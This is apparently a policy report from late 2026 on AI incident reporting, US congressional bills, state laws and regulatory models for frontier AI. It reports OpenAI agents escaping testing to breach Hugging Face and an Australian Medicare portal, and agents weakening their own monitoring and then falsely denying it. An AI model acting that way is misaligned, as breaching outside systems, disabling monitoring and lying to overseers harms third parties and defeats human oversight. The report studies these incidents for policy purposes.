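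3. **The behaviour shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena think this the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skill raises the stakes, but so does almost any improvement in a model, and a breach with no injuries and small losses is a long way from 50 deaths.

The two newer laws had also not taken effect. In July 2026 only California's was in force, and the EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August.

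Even a mandatory report would have revealed little, since the state laws require not much more than the date and a short summary, which is about what OpenAI disclosed voluntarily.

A company has to report an incident if it involved deception or showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but officials usually need the report to judge whether it did. The EU made a comparable drafting mistake in its first cyber security directive, which did not cover hackers who broke in and waited.

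Arnold and Llerena want developers to report anything unexpected that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure, even if it has caused no harm. They also want the laws to cover models that companies use only internally, since those are usually the most capable and sometimes have the fewest safeguards. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, called existing rules "fundamentally limited" for the same reason.

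Under a wider duty, a risk assessment could trigger a report, which gives companies a reason to assess less carefully or not at all. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest minimum requirements for the assessments, anonymous reports, and longer deadlines for incidents that need no urgent response. They also point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, so the federal government, which would handle a threat to national security, might never see a warning that a developer had filed in Illinois.

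### OpenAI's other cases and the Medicare portal

The breach was one of many incidents. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of these dated from May or June, before Hugging Face had told anyone it had been attacked.

In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay is harder to excuse than the breach, because for about three months officials could not check what else the agent had reached.

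On 20 October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These cases look much closer to the fourth category in the state laws than the Hugging Face breach does, because they involved interference with the developer's monitoring and a false denial. A lawyer could still argue that they did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

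The nineteen cases show that OpenAI published more than its competitors, not that its models behave worse. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose attract the most scrutiny, and a developer that keeps quiet looks safer than it is. Requiring every developer to report would remove this disadvantage, and the incidents of 2026 make a stronger case for it than for any other reform.

### What Congress did between June and September

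Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

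Trahan and Obernolte introduced their revised draft as the FRONTIER Act in July, the same week that OpenAI admitted its models had attacked Hugging Face. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one supporter called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The sponsors had been drafting the bill for weeks, so the breach cannot have prompted it, but it gave them a much better example to cite.

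The new version was stricter in several ways:

- **Incidents.** Its definition of a critical safety incident included loss of control of a model, with no requirement that anyone be hurt. The Hugging Face breach would have had a much better chance of qualifying.
- **A regulator.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive incident reports, write rules and license independent organisations to check developers' work. Three of the rules had to be started on a 180-day timetable, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
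- **Thresholds.** The June draft had covered companies by revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained a frontier model and owed the government nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had nicknamed this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose next company raised large sums before it had a product. Under the July bill the basic duties applied as soon as a developer passed the computing threshold.

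In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, called the bill the strongest proposal so far and praised its auditing provisions and narrower override of state law.

Warnings about AI grew louder in September, but there was little legislation. Tech CEOs asked for regulation, while neither Trump nor Congress hurried to provide it (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on the senators' own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

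The most promising effort was in the Senate. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge those decisions in court. The draft would also have overridden state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

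Trump signed the Accord the same day. Johnson, who was at the White House, pledged "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI safety board. A single objection blocks such a request, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate around the same time, including his health care cybersecurity bill.

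One senator's objection is weak evidence that Congress, or even that senator, opposes binding rules. Rand Paul used the same power against the chemical security standards, which almost everyone else supported. Cruz was conducting his own negotiation over binding rules and may have objected to Warner's text, his timing or the use of unanimous consent. The objection does show that Congress can fail to act even after a shock when a bill needs everyone's agreement.

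### Three bills in December

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Before the old Congress ended, members published the most demanding federal proposals yet.

The first came from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. On 19 November they released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, followed about two weeks later by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

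| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Standard a model has to meet | Set by the government | Government approval before release | No binding federal standard |
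| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would openly create the licensing system that the administration denies running, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the current approach. It would also give developers a written law, which they now lack.

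The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could also limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban AI research that runs without people.

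Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If a new Congress passed it on its first day, 3 January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028, two years after the breach. That is a long time in AI, but less than the grid standards took after the 2003 blackout.

The biggest change since June is that, as of December, none of the three leading bills would override state laws stronger than the federal rules. The June draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would both have overridden state laws. Jacobs called her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). As a result, developers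 could face a federal regulator and several state ones, the kind of duplication that the Internet Security Alliance blames for wasted spending on cyber security.

### Who would gain from the rules

Supporters of binding AI rules make arguments similar to those made for pipeline rules. Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself and that people's safety should not depend on a company's promise. Maloy makes the more conservative case that companies building the most powerful systems should show their work to outsiders before wide release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. He liked the industry's own suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company. Within a day or so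 of OpenAI's admission, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked for mandatory independent testing and incident disclosure.

Their opponents mostly object to who would benefit from the rules, rather than claiming that the models are safe. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get complicated rules that only the largest companies could follow. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points to a commercial motive, since the big American developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights erode their lead.

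The bills partly address the worry that binding rules would protect leading companies from small competitors. The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would have fallen on about five companies, so most start-ups would have faced little or nothing. The worry about open models is more serious. A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them if a regulator later finds a danger, and a testing regime built around controlled release may suit companies that never publish weights.

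Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence for the sceptics. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. The draft fits the idea that developers want rules they can accept, as the chemical companies and private water utilities did, better than the idea that they are pushing for the toughest rules available. Industry support did not make the chemical and water mandates less useful, but it did little to get them through Congress.

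### Australia and the new Congress

Australia has the clearest grievance of any government, because an American company's agent entered one of its public systems and its ministers did not learn of it until months later. By November the government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age. An Australian law could require OpenAI to report such incidents as a condition of doing business there, but Australian inspectors would have no easy way into a laboratory in San Francisco, so American legislation would reach further.

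Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The Democrats who then control the timetable can hold hearings and bring a bill to a vote, which Johnson would not promise to do. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so supporters will need Republican votes. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Trump could also veto a bill that passes, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

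## What the infrastructure record predicts for frontier AI

Mandates have begun to replace voluntary commitments on frontier AI in California and the EU, without the disaster predicted in the common argument. It is less clear whether Washington will follow, and whether the rules will last or require more than companies already promise. Of the argument's five premises, only the first clearly holds for AI in December 2026.

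| Premise | For frontier AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps exist | Met | Signatories could publicly show only about half of what they promised in 2023, and OpenAI failed to contain models it was testing |
| A visible failure creates demand for rules | Partly met | The Hugging Face breach led to bills but no federal law, and the state and EU rules owed nothing to it |
| Someone has the authority to act | Partly met | Three states and the EU have laws. Federal officials can restrict a model's export but cannot set a safety standard for all developers |
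| The rule lasts | Not met so far | Two binding federal measures have ended, and the state and EU laws are too new to judge |
| AI is like infrastructure | Partly met | Outsiders bear the harm in both, but AI changes faster and its failures are easier to miss |

The two federal measures were President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded, and the export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 19 days. The state laws have better prospects because legislatures passed them, whereas the FCC and EPA rules that collapsed within a year were agencies' readings of older laws. The main danger to the state laws is a federal override, though the leading bills in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

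### Likenesses and differences

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still suffered the breach. Chung described the same problem in infrastructure, where the owner pays for security and others receive much of the benefit. Competition makes the problem worse in AI. Mitch and colleagues point out that a laboratory may see security as something that slows it down, and has even less reason to invest in it if its rivals do not. Pipeline companies face less of this pressure because they seldom lose customers to competitors with weaker security.

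Congress also has bills ready, perhaps too many. Two days after OpenAI's admission, House members had a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the act and was pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a Senate framework for catastrophic risks and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

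After the 2003 blackout, most members of Congress supported the proposed reliability legislation, but unrelated disputes delayed it for two years. The sponsors of AI bills, by contrast, disagree about the substance, including who should test the models.

The first difference between AI and the older sectors is the number of companies. The heaviest duties in the July FRONTIER Act would have fallen on about five companies, while the United States has roughly 150,000 public drinking water systems. A regulator with a few dozen good engineers could station some of them at every frontier laboratory. But a handful of large companies can also bargain with the government separately, as Anthropic did in June.

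The technology also changes within months. Anthropic unveiled Mythos, withdrew it and got permission to restore it within about three months. A rule that required specific tests for such a model could be out of date before the public comment period ended.

Failures are also harder to see. Drivers knew within days that Colonial had shut down, but a thief who copies a model's weights may leave no trace outside the company. Even when an attack reaches the public, officials may not learn that AI was involved. The US government has no systematic way of finding out, according to *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026). In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its coding tool against 30 companies and government agencies with very little human involvement. Anthropic caught them because they were using its platform, but nobody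 would have been monitoring their use of a model they had downloaded and run on their own machines.

Egan and Nie also describe Australia's first online census, which crashed within hours in 2016. People suspected a foreign intelligence service, and investigators took months to establish that an amateur attack had brought down a poorly built system. Egan and Nie propose a review board for AI incidents with full-time experts and subpoena power. An earlier board for cyber incidents had neither, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The trigger premise depends on a body like the one they propose, because a failure can't create demand for rules if nobody can identify it.

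Opponents of AI mandates can cite rivalry with China, an argument that water utilities never had. Strict rules could slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on, a risk that Mitch and colleagues take seriously. But the rivalry is also a reason to require good security, because a laboratory that lets a foreign state copy its weights gives away the lead that its lobbyists want to protect.

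NERC, the chemical companies and the private water utilities asked for regulation before some AI developers did, with mixed results. In the week of the November elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, asked the new Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Support of this kind probably affects a bill's content more than its chances of passing.

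The most serious difference is that the first large AI failure may be too damaging to serve as a lesson. The country could survive the blackout and the Colonial shutdown, investigate them and legislate afterward. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear, even a good law two years later would do little to repair the harm. For anyone who takes that possibility seriously, Britain's device law is a better model than the pipeline directives, because ministers acted on evidence that companies were ignoring a voluntary code.

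### Should industry lead, or government?

The Trump administration wants to keep the arrangement voluntary. After the companies signed the Accord, Duball reported that the United States would stay with self-regulation. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reported that calls for tighter guardrails were mounting at the time of the signing.

Tews (2026) gives the most concrete defence of industry leadership in *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic had been letting selected partners use Mythos to find software flaws under strict confidentiality, which the partners had requested. By May it had decided that secrecy was the greater danger, and it let them share findings with regulators, the public and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Tews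 argues that only the company had the technical knowledge to see that the balance of risk had shifted, and that a federal agency would still have been drafting its comments. Tews wants government to receive a constant flow of information, turn what works into standards and set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes".

The Mythos example supports the claim about speed, but it is a favourable case, since Anthropic gave up little by sharing the fixes and improved its reputation. It is weaker evidence about a company that would have to delay a profitable release. Government can also move fast when it already holds the power. Fifteen days after the article appeared, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that made Anthropic switch off the same model. Tews accepts a floor, so the argument with those who want binding rules is largely about how high it should be and whether it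 should come before or after experience.

On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals put the case for binding rules in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, published. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They made three demands:

- Government, rather than the companies, should set mandatory safety standards.
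- Independent evaluation should be compulsory, both before release and before a company uses a model internally.
- Federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

The letter's best argument is that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", so neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies are keeping their own commitments. The pipeline programme supports this argument, since TSA could not check what operators did until it had the staff and the power to ask. But the letter does not explain where the government would find people able to set and enforce the standards, and TSA's early directives suffered from a shortage of such people.

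### Industry rules and pledges with penalties

A third approach would copy the electricity or nuclear industry, with developers writing the rules and a regulator backing them. It suits a field where a few companies hold most of the expertise. Mitch and colleagues outline the industry half of it, a Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its standards, outside audits and a dispute panel. A public register would show who was certified, and a member that failed to fix a problem could lose its certificate.

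The sketch has no regulator behind it and lacks other conditions that made INPO work. Reactor owners seldom competed for customers, each had to help pay for the others' accidents, and the NRC could close a plant. AI developers compete fiercely and don't share liability. The Commerce Department showed in June that it can take a model off the market, a power somewhat like the NRC's, but there is no industry body whose rules it could enforce. A law that combined that power with such a body would come closer to the nuclear arrangement than anything now before Congress.

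The fourth approach keeps promises voluntary but punishes those who break them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested the idea with a mathematical model. Two developers race through W steps for a prize B. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out its winnings. When the prize is much larger than any income along the way, the reasoning runs as follows:

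1. Two careful developers share the prize, so each earns about B/2W per step.
2. Two careless ones finish s times faster but keep the prize with probability 1 − p, so each earns s(1 − p)B/2W. The pair is better off being careful if p > 1 − 1/s.
3. A careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p)B/W per step, and the careful one gets almost nothing.
4. Suppose a developer thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or careless. Adding the two cases, care earns B/2W and carelessness earns 3s(1 − p)B/2W. Care is the better bet only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

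With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each has an incentive to cut corners.

Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Punishing every risk-taker also suppressed risks below 33 percent, which the model counts as worth taking. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in dangerous races, but early in a technology's life nobody knows which races those are. Letting developers choose whether to promise care, and punishing only those who broke the promise, avoided this problem. Corner-cutting generally stayed common where the risk was low and became rarer where it did harm. Developers who refused to promise gained no easy advantage, because those who had promised were careful only with rivals who had done the same.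 OpenAI and Anthropic have since written similar conditions about competitors into their safety frameworks.

The model leaves out much of what matters in AI, since it assumes that rivals can see a broken promise and that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If outsiders also lost an amount H in a disaster, carelessness would stop being worthwhile overall at p = (1 − 1/s) × B/(B + H). If H were nine times the prize, that threshold would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Above the threshold, developers who refused to promise would still go unpunished.

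The penalties in the model are also severe. In the main case, a cheat's speed falls by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, and cheating reappears when punishing does too much harm to the punisher. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not slow a leading developer at all, and the Accord has no penalty. The model supports a kind of pledge that no AI company has yet signed.

### Cost, coverage and detail

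Mitch and colleagues compare four designs, ranging from a full mandate to voluntary cooperation. The ratings below are theirs, and the precedents are approximate.

| Option | Who it would cover | Security | Burden on developers | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards set by law | Every developer above a computing threshold | High | Heavy | Chemical plant standards |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | FedRAMP for cloud services |
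| Industry certification | Developers that join | Medium-low | Light in one comparison, moderate in another | Payment card rules |
| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that take part | Low | Little or none | Information-sharing centres |

The first option has the strictest penalties. In the researchers' example, fines for a systemic security failure start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days. The second option would be quicker to start because it needs no new law, only White House guidance and changes to purchasing rules. But if those rules were too demanding, they would drive away the developers the government wants to buy from.

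These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. The researchers drew on seven existing regimes and 17 interviews from early 2025, before the incidents of 2026. They focused mainly on theft, misuse and tampering, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped on their own. Security standards would help prevent such escapes, but they would not determine which models are safe to build. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mostly on how dangerous one expects AI to become, with strict government standards if catastrophe is plausible.

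*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how detailed the rules should be. It compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a prescribed testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting with principles, closely monitoring how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise so that rules can become more specific over time.

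This advice rests on assumptions that still look reasonable, including that safety practices are immature and that regulators are better at judging a company's plan than at writing detailed rules. Anthropic effectively conceded the first when it called its own tests less exact than it had hoped. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

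The electricity industry moved toward more specific rules, as recommended, when fixed criteria replaced each utility's own judgement about which assets were critical, but the change took more than eight years. TSA moved in the opposite direction in 2022, from prescribed steps to required outcomes. The 2018 water act shows the danger of adopting only half the advice, since Congress gave utilities a broad duty but gave EPA too few ways to check compliance. California has so far made the same choice for frontier AI.

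### Four events and their likely consequences

| Event | First binding step | Legal route | Likely delay | New federal law within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state steals model weights | Security conditions on the company concerned | Export controls, federal contracts | Weeks to months | Unlikely |
| AI causes an outage that the public feels | Orders to the operators, and perhaps a block on the model | Existing powers over each sector, export controls | Days to weeks | Possible |
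| A model escapes a test and does little harm | Probably none | None beyond reporting duties | Bills and pledges within weeks | Unlikely |
| A company breaks its own safety framework | A state investigation, then stricter audits | State AI laws, consumer protection law | Months to a year or more | Unlikely |

A theft of model weights would resemble Salt Typhoon in that it would alarm officials but go unnoticed by most people. The state definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, so a developer might not have to report a theft that had not yet caused any. Commerce could make continued sales conditional on better security, much as it lifted the June controls after Anthropic improved its safeguards. An agency could also write security conditions into its contracts.

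After an AI-caused outage, regulators would probably direct their first orders at the companies that suffered it. TSA can issue a security directive to pipeline operators and FERC can order a new grid standard, but neither regulates the company that made the model. Developers might face nothing more than an export restriction until Congress acted. Public harm would improve the chances of the bills already in draft, as it did for the grid and drug laws, but it would not guarantee passage. Patients felt the effects of the Change Healthcare attack for months, and Congress has still not passed a law in response. If investigators took as long to establish the cause as they did in Australia, much of the public's attention would be gone before they finished.

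The kill switch bill followed the Hugging Face breach, a contained escape, by two days, and the Accord followed it by 70. On day 135, the White House set deadlines for hiring auditors. A second escape of the same size would probably lead to similar measures and perhaps get less attention. It would matter more if it exposed a false statement to regulators or if the victim were a hospital.

That would turn an escape into a compliance scandal, and compliance is where the states have the clearest powers. California can already penalise a large developer that ignores its own published framework. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A scandal would probably lead to better verification rather than new safety limits. Better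 verification was the remedy for Pentagon contractors, many of whom now need an independent assessment of whether they meet requirements they already had.

### Forecasts for 2027

Congress passed the drug act about eight months after the elixir deaths, the incident-reporting law 312 days after the Colonial attack and the grid law 725 days after the blackout. Counted from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026, the same delays would put an AI law in mid-March 2027, late May 2027 or July 2028. But these delays come only from incidents that led to laws, and most incidents did not.

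Congress has become more favourable to AI regulation. The new Democratic majorities plan many AI bills (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026), and the party thinks the speed of AI development demands action (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates for Senate majority leader asking for a "day-one plan" and a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. Four days later Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the post, promised mandatory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, 2026).

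Getting a bill past Trump is harder. Democrats will hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need at least eleven, along with a few dozen House Republicans. McQue (2026), *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Lawmakers also have other targets. The tracker in Hendrix and Jackson (2026), *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, sorts their planned investigations into ten groups, which include Nvidia's chip sales, data centres and Elon Musk as well as AI companies and policy.

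The chances below are rough estimates from these precedents and the politics of December 2026.

| Forecast | Chance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts binding safety duties for frontier developers during 2027, if no incident is worse than those of 2026 | 20 percent | Several Republican senators sponsor one bill by spring, or Trump endorses it |
| Congress does so within a year of an AI-caused outage that millions of people feel | 40 percent | Congress responds only with grants, hearings or a reporting duty |
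| Detailed federal safety rules bind developers by the end of 2027 | 5 percent | A law with emergency powers or very short deadlines |
| The California, New York and Illinois laws are all in force at the end of 2027 | 85 percent | A court suspends one, or a federal override gets through the Senate |
| Washington again blocks or delays a frontier model using powers it already has | 60 percent | Congress limits export controls on models, or the administration publishes fixed criteria and keeps to them |

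The Accord's deadlines at the ends of December and January will be the first test. If a company misses a deadline and faces no consequences, the Accord will look much like the pledges before it. If all six companies publish embarrassing audit findings and then fix the problems, that would be good evidence for the voluntary approach.

In the first half of the year, the clearest sign in Congress will be whether one bill displaces the others and reaches a committee vote with Republican support. Funding for the Commerce Department's testing centre also matters, because a new law would have little effect without staff to enforce it. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how staffing changes have affected the centre.

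The states will provide the best evidence on whether AI mandates work. New York or California could bring a first case against a developer for breaking its own framework, or receive a report about an incident the company had not already made public. If neither happens by December 2027 but journalists and whistleblowers keep finding breaches, the state laws will be binding only in the way the 2018 water act was.
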